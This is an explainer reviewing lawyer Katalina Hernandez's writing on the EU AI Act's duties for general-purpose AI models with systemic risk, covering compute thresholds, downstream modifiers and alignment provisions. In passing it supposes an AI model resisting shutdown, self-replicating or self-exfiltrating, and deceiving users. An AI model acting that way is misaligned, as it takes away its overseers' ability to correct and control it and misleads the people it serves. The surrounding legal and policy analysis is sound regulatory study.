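# Katalina Hernandez on the EU AI Act's Rules for General-Purpose AI with Systemic Risk

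## Who Katalina Hernandez is and the law she writes about

Katalina Hernandez (also Katalina Hernandez Delgado) is a lawyer who writes about what the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act means for AI safety research. The Act, a 2024 law that applies across the EU, includes rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which companies can build into many products. Large language models are the main example. The strictest duties under these rules apply to developers of the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to such models. Hernandez has written mainly about those duties and whether they cover alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Most of her posts are on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their work,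 but she also posts on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum and Substack.

### Her background and aims

Hernandez earned a law degree in London and went into corporate AI governance, which involves deciding how a company may use AI and keeping that use lawful. In *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher (ShortForm)*, her page of short posts, she mentions a former job as Responsible AI Lead across eight jurisdictions at a multinational half-owned by the consultancy Accenture. By 2026 she was Head of Legal at EquiStamp, which does AI safety evaluations. Her expertise is legal. "I am not a ML engineer or an alignment researcher", she wrote in *Scaling AI Regulation* (March 2025), her first long post on the subject.

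Hernandez says on her LessWrong profile that she aims to bring technical safety research into enforceable law before it is too late to matter. She means research on alignment, interpretability (studying what happens inside a model when it produces an output) and control (keeping a model from doing harm even if its aims are wrong). She says she reads safety papers, reproduces their core claims, matches them to concrete legal obligations and proposes how a company could meet those obligations.

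*AI Safety Policy needs to train Legal Practitioners* (2026) gives her fullest account of why she works this way. During her degree, a practising barrister covered for an absent teacher and taught from the handbook he used in court. The regular teacher came back horrified, and the barrister was reprimanded, because none of his material would be in the exam. Hernandez calls this her first lesson about policy. A law's effect depends on the people inside companies who turn it into procedures, and in AI those people are often privacy and compliance lawyers who have never encountered AI safety ideas. So she explains the law to safety researchers and safety research to lawyers. Her LessWrong posts are for the researchers. They are explainers and prompts for debate more than legal opinions, and she closed *Scaling AI Regulation* by asking readers to tear it apart.

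### What she has written

The posts that matter for her reading of the Act run from March to September 2025:

- *Scaling AI Regulation* (11 March 2025). Regulation can work only if it follows safety research, she argues, and the Act does little to fund or direct that research.
- *For Policy's Sake* (4 April 2025). If regulators treat AI safety and AI security as one thing, a developer could present protection against outside attackers as proof that the model itself behaves safely.
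- A short post on Recital 110 (spring 2025). A recital is a numbered paragraph before a law's articles that helps to interpret them and creates no duty by itself. Hernandez reported that this one mentions alignment with human intent.
- *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* (22 April 2025). This is her guide to a public consultation by the European Commission, the EU's executive, and her most detailed treatment of the rules.
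- *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (20 September 2025). A ban on artificial general intelligence would need measurable thresholds, as nuclear treaties have, instead of a definition by catastrophic result. The post is about a hypothetical ban, so it bears on the Act only indirectly.

Hernandez's profile lists her post on an AGI ban with 253 points and 63 comments, the consultation guide with 62 points and 13 comments, and *Scaling AI Regulation* with 3 points and one comment. Readers have therefore publicly checked her claims about the Act much less than her best-known post.

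The rules were still changing when she wrote the consultation guide. The Code of Practice, a voluntary text that helps developers show they meet the Act's duties, was still in its third draft, and the final version came out in July 2025. Her detailed comments on the Code on LessWrong concern the third draft. She mentioned the final text in passing in August 2025, when she suggested that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who had led work on its safety and security chapter, was an obvious candidate for a new UN scientific panel on AI. Her 2026 post on training lawyers is about who implements AI law and does not discuss the Code's content.

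In May 2025 she also proposed a piece that would have gone further than any of these. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, already had a general summary of the Act online. On LessWrong, and on the EA Forum in *Katalina Hernandez's Quick takes*, she offered to write a companion of three to five pages for alignment and interpretability researchers and people working on long-term governance. As she set it out in *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher (ShortForm)*, it would have had four parts:

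1. the provisions on transparency, human oversight and systemic risk;
2. notes on how technical tools such as interpretability, evaluations and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people struggle to check) might fit into conformity assessments, and on the exemptions for research;
3. commentary on loopholes and on compliance habits that could shape what companies do;
4. what the Act leaves out about misalignment and risks from the most advanced models.

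A commenter suggested waiting for the final Code, and she agreed. No such summary appears among her LessWrong posts up to late September 2025, two months after the final Code came out. That is a pity, because the fourth part is the one a lawyer with her interests was best placed to write. The plan also covers topics from two separate sets of rules in the Act, a division that is easy for outsiders to miss. Human oversight and conformity assessment are requirements for high-risk AI systems, while systemic risk falls under the rules for general-purpose AI models.

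### Two tracks in one law

Under the Act, an AI system is roughly the finished product, such as a program that sorts job applications or a chatbot on a bank's website. A model is the trained component inside it. The Act regulates the two separately.

The rules for AI systems depend on how the systems are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring. It puts heavy requirements on high-risk uses, including recruitment software and exam scoring, and much lighter requirements or none on other uses. A developer can therefore face strict rules for one product and almost none for another, even if both run on the same model.

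The rules for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, regardless of what anyone later builds with it. According to Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025), lawmakers added them hastily, late in the drafting, after large generative models appeared in late 2022. The provider must meet these obligations. A provider is the company or person that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. Hernandez explained in the consultation guide that a model can trigger obligations before it becomes part of any consumer product, so decisions about training and release already have legal consequences.

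Article 53 contains the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider must

- keep technical documentation of the model and hand it over on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- give the companies that build on the model the information they need to understand its abilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
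- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes a model has above a certain amount of training compute. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level. They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack. They must also "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, as quoted in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* by LawAI, a legal research institute. LawAI warns that the reporting duty depends on the definition of a serious incident and that the duty's scope is uncertain. The Act defines a serious incident by harm that an AI *system* has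 led to, a concept from its separate rules for AI systems that fits models awkwardly.

In *Scaling AI Regulation*, an early piece, Hernandez described most of the obligations on developers as drafting technical documentation and submitting it to regulators, which she said was little different from what companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. That is a fair description of much of Article 53, but Article 55 also requires providers to test the model, reduce the risks they find and secure the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). She also complained that the EU had given no meaningful guidance on what adequate technical compliance would be. This was a sound criticism in March 2025, because Article 55 refers to the state of the art but names no tests, a gap left largely for the Code to fill.

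### Act, guidelines and Code

Three texts now govern general-purpose models, and they differ in legal force.

The Act binds. As an EU regulation it applies directly in every member state, and a provider that breaks it can face a fine.

The Commission's guidelines are its published interpretation of the Act's scope: what counts as a general-purpose model, who counts as a provider, and how to estimate training compute. They don't bind providers, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the Act means. But the Commission enforces the rules for these models, so a provider that interprets the Act differently should expect the Commission to dispute its reading.

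The Code of Practice covers how to comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted it, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter is only for providers of the most advanced models. Signing is voluntary. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* quotes its stated purpose as helping providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones". A provider that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) adds that such a provider may face closer scrutiny from regulators. Hernandez expected this arrangement to make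 the Code the "de facto compliance baseline", which seems to describe its practical weight better than "voluntary" does. The Verfassungsblog article also treated the Code as consequential, but warned before the Code was published that it threatened to undermine the Act.

Hernandez conflates the guidelines and the Code in her consultation guide. The consultation, open to anyone until 22 May 2025, was about the guidelines. Yet she promises a summary of what the "GPAI Codes of Practice" (general-purpose AI) will include, and she titles the short version "What the GPAI Codes of Practice will actually Regulate". The text that follows is almost entirely about the draft guidelines, covering compute thresholds, the line between a new model and a new version, and the point at which someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider. The first section of her longer breakdown is correctly labelled "Content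 of the Guidelines".

The slip could have sent readers to the wrong consultation. The Code had its own feedback process, and written comments on its third draft were due by 30 March 2025, three weeks before her post, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Only working-group participants and observers could submit them. She nonetheless advised readers to study the draft's safety and security section, and she listed how the Code could embed meaningful safety standards among the topics for feedback. The consultation she described was the right place for views on compute thresholds or fine-tuning, but not for proposals that the Code require interpretability work. The post's figures and definitions are best read as those of the draft guidelines of April 2025, and readers now need another source for the Code.

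### Dates, and the 2026 amendment

The rules for general-purpose models took effect in stages.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties in Articles 53 and 55 begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

The one-year gap between the start of providers' duties and the start of enforcement was deliberate. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes it as an adaptation period in which providers had to comply, from August 2025, but the Commission could not yet compel or punish them. The Commission's powers took effect on schedule, and the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests three weeks later, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI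 providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Hernandez had these dates right in April 2025, but her heading for the paragraph on older models, "Enter into force: 2 August 2027", could mislead readers into thinking the regime began then. In the paragraph, she explains that only models released before August 2025 get the extra two years and that anything newer must comply at once. She also noted a concession in the draft guidelines that providers of older models would not have to retrain them, or make them unlearn data, to comply.

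The Act has changed since she wrote. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It mainly changes the rules for AI systems. According to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, it delays the high-risk requirements by 16 months, to December 2027, for listed uses such as recruitment, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI inside regulated products. From December 2026, the amendment also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

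The amendment seems to have left the duties of model providers unchanged. According to the information page, it rolled back nothing already in force, and those duties had applied for almost a year by then. Aimperia's *AiActs*, a compliance tool's website and so a weaker source, explicitly lists them among the obligations the amendment left alone. The better evidence is that enforcement began on 2 August 2026, six days after the amendment took effect. The amendment did expand the remit of the AI Office, which supervises the models. NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing* reports that the office gained exclusive competence over certain AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

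## Which models and developers the rules reach

Whether the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to a developer depends mostly on how much computation went into training the model. Computation is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. In *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, Hernandez explained the thresholds that the AI Office proposed in its April draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). The European Commission published the final text, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), on 18 July. Her outline still applies, but several numbers and two of the rules changed, so a developer who relied on her guide today would get some answers wrong.

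### When a model counts as general-purpose

The Act gives no test for whether a model can perform a wide enough range of tasks to count as general-purpose. The closest it comes is a recital about models with at least a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and a large amount of training data. The AI Office's draft turned this into a presumption that a model was general-purpose if it could generate text or images and took more than 10²² FLOP to train, unless there was evidence to the contrary. Hernandez called this "a crude but actionable standard", which is fair.

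The Commission raised the draft figure to 10²³ FLOP and now calls it an "indicative criterion" rather than a presumption. The model must also be able to generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission says some of the small models behind the draft figure came from academic groups and research non-profits, which it decided were not representative of the models the law should cover. A model that only transcribes speech is still outside the rules even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unusually capable model below the threshold can still fall inside them. Hernandez gives a speech-only model as an example of one the draft did not presume to be general-purpose, but the Commission now counts speech as language, so such a model can meet the criterion.

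Many models exceed even the higher threshold. The research group Epoch AI counted at least 201 that do and another 126 that may, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

A developer's location makes no difference if the model reaches the EU market. An American company that sells access over the internet to European customers is a provider. The final guidelines add that if a developer clearly excludes the EU from a model's distribution, another company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider.

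### The line for systemic risk

The Act itself sets the threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, so the guidelines could not change it. The Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen before training starts.

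Hernandez describes all this correctly but leaves out how a provider can contest the classification, which the draft guidelines also covered only briefly. Under the final guidelines, the provider has to produce evidence, such as benchmark results, that its model is not among the most advanced. Pointing to safeguards doesn't help, because the European Commission considers that a well-protected model still poses systemic risks and needs continued mitigation. The duties still apply while the Commission considers the case.

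Hernandez overstates the novelty of using training compute in regulation. She writes in her summary that it is becoming a legally actionable proxy for capability and risk "for the first time", but US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 also set numerical compute thresholds, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes. She may well be right in her narrower claim that the EU was the first to propose compute as a sign of *generality*.

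The 10²⁵ threshold seems to have stayed the same through 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September survey of compute rules, lists it as in force. The Commission can change it through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise it to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

### Estimating training compute

Providers can estimate compute in two ways, and Hernandez gives both. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they actually achieved. The architecture method works from the design of the model. For large language models of the standard transformer type, it comes down to a short formula:

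FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is there because processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and the learning step that follows takes about four more.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold of 10²⁵. That would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about three weeks at half their peak speed. If the developer then uses another 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data, the total reaches 1.05 × 10²⁵ and the Act presumes systemic risk.

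The developer would have to notify earlier under the final guidelines than under the draft. In the draft, the AI Office asked providers to estimate only the main pre-training run in advance, so this developer would have started with an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ and had no duty to notify until it knew that later work would take the total over the threshold. The Commission now wants providers to estimate the total before the run begins, so a developer that already plans the extra training must notify at the start.

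The accepted margin of error also grew, from the 5% Hernandez reported to a final 30% of the reported estimate. A model with an estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ could therefore have a true figure anywhere from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 1.17 × 10²⁵. For models this close to the threshold, classification depends partly on the provider's honest best judgement.

Her formula uses "Parameters", but the draft specified the parameters *active* each time the model processes a token. In a mixture-of-experts model, only some parts of the network run for each token. Training such a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, on 15 trillion tokens would take 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all its parameters in the formula gives 9 × 10²⁵, which is twenty times too high. The Commission now offers the formula only for dense models, in which every parameter is always active.

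The final guidelines' rules on which compute to count are broadly as Hernandez described them, but more detailed. Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and generating private synthetic data all count. If a developer generates 100 synthetic samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Hernandez wrote that synthetic data counts even when someone else made it, but the guidelines exclude the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. They also exclude safety testing, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities the developer distils into a smaller one.

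### New models and new versions

A provider must draw up documentation for each model, so it matters when an update counts as a new model. In the draft, a new large pre-training run always produced a new model. An update by the same developer could also produce one if it used more than a third of the relevant compute threshold, that is, more than about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP for the basic duties or 3 × 10²⁴ for the systemic-risk duties. Exceeding that amount was enough on its own for the basic duties, and for the systemic-risk duties it created a presumption that the model's risk had changed. Hernandez added the condition that the update must also significantly change the model's risk profile, which made the rule sound less strict than it was.

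The Commission dropped this rule for the original developer. Anything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, now counts as part of the same model. Hernandez had wondered how the rule would affect the way companies structure releases such as GPT-4, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Whether these count as separate models now depends on whether each had its own pre-training run, regardless of its name.

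The European Commission says the extra two years for older models cover them "throughout their entire lifecycle". Even a much-improved version released in 2026 would therefore seem to have until August 2027 to comply, if it is built on the same pre-training run as a model that was on the market before August 2025.

Hernandez saw the version rule as a place for safety researchers to argue for stronger reclassification triggers, because small training updates can change capabilities quickly. Instead, no update by the original provider now leads to reclassification as a new model. This may matter little for models above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, because their providers must continuously assess and mitigate systemic risk. That duty covers updates that make a model more dangerous however little compute they use, including the small ones Hernandez worried about, which a compute trigger would have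 missed.

### Downstream modifiers

The rules are much looser for a downstream modifier, someone who changes another company's model. Hernandez called the treatment of modifiers one of the most consequential parts of the guidelines for open-source developers and fine-tuning companies. She thought it gave regulators a legal basis to intervene when a modified model develops dangerous capabilities after release.

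The draft used the same fixed triggers here, a third of each threshold. The final guidelines use a third of the compute that went into the original model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, lists the threshold as unchanged, but for large models the two versions differ greatly. Hernandez's own wording was ambiguous because, for systemic-risk models, she wrote of a third of the model's "training compute" and then gave the draft's fixed figure in brackets.

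| Compute of the original model | Modifier's trigger in the draft | Modifier's trigger in the final guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ | 10²³ |
| 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ for basic duties; 10²⁴ for systemic-risk duties | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ for basic duties; 3 × 10²⁴ for systemic-risk duties | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the modifier cannot know or estimate this | as above | 3 × 10²⁴ |

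In the third row, a modifier would need to use 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to become a provider, which is more than it takes to train a presumed systemic-risk model from scratch. A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the modification would have had the full systemic-risk duties under the draft but has none under the final criterion. The last row is also odd, because a modifier that cannot find out how much compute the original model used faces a lower threshold than one that can.

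The second row shows a gap in the final rules. The draft had a separate rule, which Hernandez reported, for a modifier who pushed a smaller model past 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but the final section on modifiers has no such rule. The 9 × 10²⁴ model would cross that line if its own developer added 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. If another company added the same training, the added compute would be below the one-third trigger, and by the compute criterion nobody would have systemic-risk duties for the result.

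Compute is only an indicator here as well. The European Commission says a modifier becomes a provider only if the change to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk is significant, and it promises to assess each case individually. But in its *General FAQ*, it says modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", namely above the one-third compute threshold. *AI Agents Under EU Law* still gave the one-third rule in April 2026. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and training data, unless the original model had systemic risk. In that case, the modifier takes on all the systemic-risk duties, as Hernandez said.

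Her call for stronger triggers is most persuasive for modified models. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that people who modify models can improve their capabilities or compromise their safety features, which can make rules for the original developers ineffective. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet its one-third criterion, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". In its draft, the AI Office assumed that no downstream modification at the time significantly changed systemic risk. That assumption was convenient, but it was doubtful for models whose weights anyone can download.

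Hernandez planned to take this further in a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, "Regulating Downstream Modifiers in the EU: Federated Compliance and the Causality–Liability Gap", listed on her EA Forum profile. No paper under that title seems to have come out by early December 2026, so its conclusions aren't known. The paper was to test a proposal by Hacker and Holweg. Their paper, *The regulation of fine-tuning*, combines a compute threshold with "consequence scanning", a check on whether a modification creates or increases risk. It also proposes "federated compliance", in which the original developer and the modifier share the work of complying. Consequence scanning could catch dangerous changes that use too little compute for the one-third rule to cover, though somebody would have to run it on a very large number of fine-tunes.

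### The open-source exemption

Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Hernandez set out these conditions accurately but did not list the exempted duties. These developers do not have to prepare the technical documentation, provide information to companies that build on the model, or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

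The Commission relaxed two conditions after Hernandez wrote. She warned that offering paid support would end the exemption, as the draft implied, but developers may now sell optional support as long as users can get the model without buying the support. Licences may also include proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses. A model still does not qualify if its licence allows only non-commercial use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users.

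Releasing a systemic-risk model openly does not exempt its provider from any of the duties. A developer who publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP has the same duties as one who keeps them secret.

### How good a proxy is compute?

Hernandez doubts that compute is the best benchmark, but she values it because it doesn't depend on subjective tests of capability and because it could lead to continuous monitoring and reporting of large training runs, which she thinks alignment researchers could build around. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy but the most suitable one at present. A developer can estimate it fairly easily, and can do so from its own budget before training begins, when capability tests aren't yet possible. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by LawAI, defends such thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that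 deserve closer scrutiny.

The reporting system is less useful to outside researchers than she hoped. Providers send their figures to the Commission, which must protect trade secrets. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no one has an independent technical way to check that the figures are accurate.

The case against the compute threshold has grown since April 2025. Reasoning models do better on hard problems when they run for longer before answering, and that computation happens after training. *Beyond Training* finds that no existing compute regime attaches any duty to it. The training that teaches a model to reason does count, so a developer can't avoid the threshold merely by moving effort from pre-training to reinforcement learning. But two models with the same training compute can now differ greatly in ability. The think tank CERRE (2025) warns that distillation,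 fine-tuning and small specialised models may soon make compute a poor proxy for risk. Distillation is a particular weakness because the count excludes the parent model's training, and a small model can inherit abilities that took far more than 10²⁵ FLOP to produce.

The Act reaches models below the compute threshold mainly by letting the Commission designate them as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. In 2025, Hernandez encouraged safety researchers to apply for the panel's 60 places, noting that it would advise on this kind of classification. The criteria include benchmark results, autonomy and the number of business users, so the Commission can designate a distilled or heavily post-trained model that falls below the threshold.

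Designation is slower than the presumption, however. Someone has to notice the model first, and systemic-risk duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision, which may be well after release. The model must also have capabilities or impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models. A fine-tune that strips the safeguards from an older model may be dangerous without coming near that standard. Designation is a reasonable backstop for small models that turn out to be as capable as the leading ones, but it does little about the cheap downstream changes that worried Hernandez.

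## What the rules say about alignment

### Recital 110

On 14 April 2025, Hernandez wrote that the alignment community had won a major regulatory victory that many had missed. Recital 110 of the Act mentions "alignment with human intent", and as far as she knew, no earlier law or major regulatory text had used the word "alignment". She guessed that the Future of Life Institute had pushed for it. At least two LessWrong readers replied that they hadn't known about the mention, but Hernandez thought that people who work closely on EU policy probably did. Calling it "unnoticed" therefore seems fair only for alignment forums.

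Hernandez called alignment a "key focus area" of the recital, which is too strong. The official text, on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, lists eight kinds of risk that "international approaches have so far identified", so lawmakers were reporting other people's concerns. Alignment is part of the first, which covers intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The others include chemical and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, discrimination and disinformation.

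The recital covers more of what alignment and control researchers study than she suggested. It also names models that copy themselves or train other models, and it says that systemic risk depends on a model's autonomy, its access to tools and the potential to remove its guardrails.

*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, including their sources. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers to large-scale effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and doesn't mention alignment. Recital 110 helps clarify the term. According to *Recitals*, a page on an unofficial guide to the Act, a recital creates no duty, but courts and regulators use it when an article is ambiguous.

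Suppose a provider found that its model sometimes resisted being shut down, and argued that this had nothing to do with systemic risk. The AI Office could cite Recital 110 as evidence that lawmakers had failures of control in mind, and then enforce Article 55, but it could not fine the provider for breaching the recital itself. It would still have to show that the behaviour could lead to harm on the scale that the definition of systemic risk requires.

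The recital has already had some influence on the final Code, which cites it, together with Article 55(1), as the legal basis for the commitment to identify systemic risks. Calling the phrase a "victory" is generous, since it is only half an item in a list, but Hernandez was right that it was worth knowing about.

### Alignment in the technical documentation

In the LessWrong version of the announcement, in *Musings from a Lawyer turned AI Safety researcher (ShortForm)*, Hernandez added that the Act mentions alignment in the technical documentation "that AI developers must make publicly available". The Act does mention alignment there, but it doesn't require developers to make that documentation public.

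The mention of alignment is in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI*, which lists what the documentation must contain. Section 2, which applies only to models with systemic risk, requires a detailed description, "where applicable", of adversarial testing and of "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning". Alignment here seems to mean a stage of training, such as rewarding a model for answers that human raters prefer. Under this clause, a provider has to describe what it did at that stage but does not have to say whether the model ended up with the intended aims, although the same section separately requires evaluation results.

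Section 1 requires providers to document their key design choices, the rationale and assumptions behind them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". This less conspicuous line may be more useful to alignment researchers because it covers something close to the aims a developer tried to give its model. It also applies to general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold, except those under the open-source exemption.

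Providers do not have to publish any of this documentation. According to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, they must give it to the AI Office and national authorities on request, and the recipients must keep it confidential. The only document that providers must publish under the article is the summary of training content.

The final Code goes slightly further. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) reproduces the text on an unofficial website; Zacherl was a vice-chair of one of the groups that wrote the safety and security chapter. The transparency chapter encourages signatories to consider publishing some of their documentation. In the safety and security chapter, signatories commit to publishing summaries of their risk frameworks and model reports "as necessary". An alignment researcher outside the company may therefore get a summary, but has no right under these provisions to see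 the detailed description of how the company trained its model to behave.

### Safety and security

Hernandez had made a broader argument about terms ten days earlier, in *For Policy's Sake*. She wanted regulators to separate two things:

- **AI safety** protects people from harm that comes from the AI's own behaviour. Her examples include a medical AI that gives bad advice and an agent that deceives its users. The relevant research includes alignment and interpretability.
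- **AI security** protects the AI from people who attack it. Her examples include stealing a model and fooling a facial recognition system with a specially designed patch. The relevant techniques include encryption and adversarial robustness training, which teaches a model to withstand inputs designed to mislead it.

Hernandez's main example is a provider that offers adversarial robustness tests as proof of safety. The tests might show that outsiders can't easily trick the model, but they show little about how it behaves when nobody is attacking it. A medical chatbot could resist every known trick and still recommend a dangerous dose to an ordinary patient. She warned that if regulators accepted the tests, the most capable developers could "meet the letter of the law" while missing its purpose.

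In the comments, Hernandez wrote that the vast majority of policymakers she had talked to had never heard of mechanistic interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and thought of alignment as "some sort of security ideal".

She raises the main objection herself, which is that safety and security overlap. If an attacker tricks a self-driving car into ignoring pedestrians, the security failure becomes a safety failure. Engineers often work on both at once, and a strict division could push them into isolated teams. She answers that the division is for policy work, where it helps regulators and companies decide who is responsible for which problem. She had found it useful with teams trying to do this. Commenters mostly discussed her writing style, though one said he was still unsure how clearer terms would make a catastrophe less likely.

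Her answer works for the easy cases but is hard to apply to some of her own examples. She lists "stopping autonomous agents from self-replicating or self-exfiltrating code" under security. But when an agent copies itself without permission, the harm comes from the AI's own behaviour, so by her definition it belongs under safety. The protections may be the same as those against theft, such as locking down the servers, but the cause is different. If a company left this problem only to its cybersecurity team, it might never ask why the agent tried to escape.

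Adversarial testing can be misclassified as either safety or security work. In the post, Hernandez warns that a provider could pass off a security measure as safety. In a comment, she describes the reverse mistake, where regulators treat adversarial testing purely as a security matter although its aim may be to prevent harm to people. The test's purpose seems to matter more than its name. A red team that looks for ways to steal the model is doing security work, while one that looks for conditions under which the model deceives its users is doing safety work.

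Article 55 separates safety from security to a fair degree. It puts adversarial testing under model evaluation, "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks", and has a separate duty on cybersecurity. The final Code has one commitment on safety mitigations and another on security mitigations against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A provider that offered only robustness tests would leave many of these requirements unmet.

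### Articles 13, 14 and 15

To connect her distinction to the law, Hernandez turned mainly to three articles on AI systems.

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for the people who deploy it to interpret its output. Hernandez points out that the Act doesn't define "sufficiently transparent". A company might meet the requirement with common explainability tools, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result, without examining how the model reached that result. She wants the standards for Article 13 to include interpretability research.

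Article 14 requires human oversight that prevents or minimises risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The person overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output correctly with the tools available. Hernandez argues that such oversight depends on interpretability, because "oversight without insight is just observation", and on alignment and control methods that let a person step in when a system behaves unexpectedly.

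Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Hernandez first lists it among the articles relevant to safety and then describes it as the core of the Act's security obligations. It is more relevant to safety than she allows, since an inaccurate medical system can hurt people even when no one attacks it.

All three articles apply to high-risk AI systems, not to general-purpose models as such. Article 55 is the relevant provision for the models in her later consultation guide, and *For Policy's Sake* gives that article's evaluation duties a single line. The developer of a frontier model must meet Article 13's transparency standard only if it also provides a high-risk system, though a reader could easily conclude that every such developer must meet it.

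The Act's rules for high-risk systems might indirectly push model developers to explain their models better. A software company that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's model must meet Articles 13 to 15, and Article 53 requires the model's provider to give the company the information it needs to comply. Customers in regulated fields might therefore press developers for better explanations, but that pressure will come late because the 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules.

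Hernandez's point that transparency is undefined still holds. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk systems, and they missed two deadlines. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management. Interpretability researchers still have time to influence the rest.

### Her criticism of the third draft

Hernandez's most specific complaints about alignment concern the Code. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* came out in March 2025, and its drafters said they had focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the text. In the comments on *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation*, Hernandez criticized the draft's safety and security section for raising misalignment in a "this may be relevant to include" tone, without saying how providers should document specific misalignment risks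 and what they did about them. Hernandez also objected that the section did not mention interpretability, even where it discussed transparency.

Hernandez was replying to a commenter she calls Ariel, whose organisation had supported the work on the Code. Ariel had objected to her claim that AI safety was under-represented, pointing out that many safety organisations had contributed and that almost all the chairs and vice-chairs were respected governance researchers. Hernandez accepted this and changed the post to say that more feedback from alignment and interpretability researchers was needed. The stronger wording is still in one of her short posts.

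On misalignment, Ariel replied that the draft already included loss of control among its selected systemic risks, and that an appendix had more useful material, though some of it needed work to fit the language of the Act. Ariel did not dispute that the draft left out interpretability, and gave two reasons for leaving it out. First, the Code is meant to be outcome-based, so it specifies what providers should achieve and lets them choose the method. It mentions evaluations mainly because the Act does. Second, interpretability methods were not yet good enough to be made mandatory.

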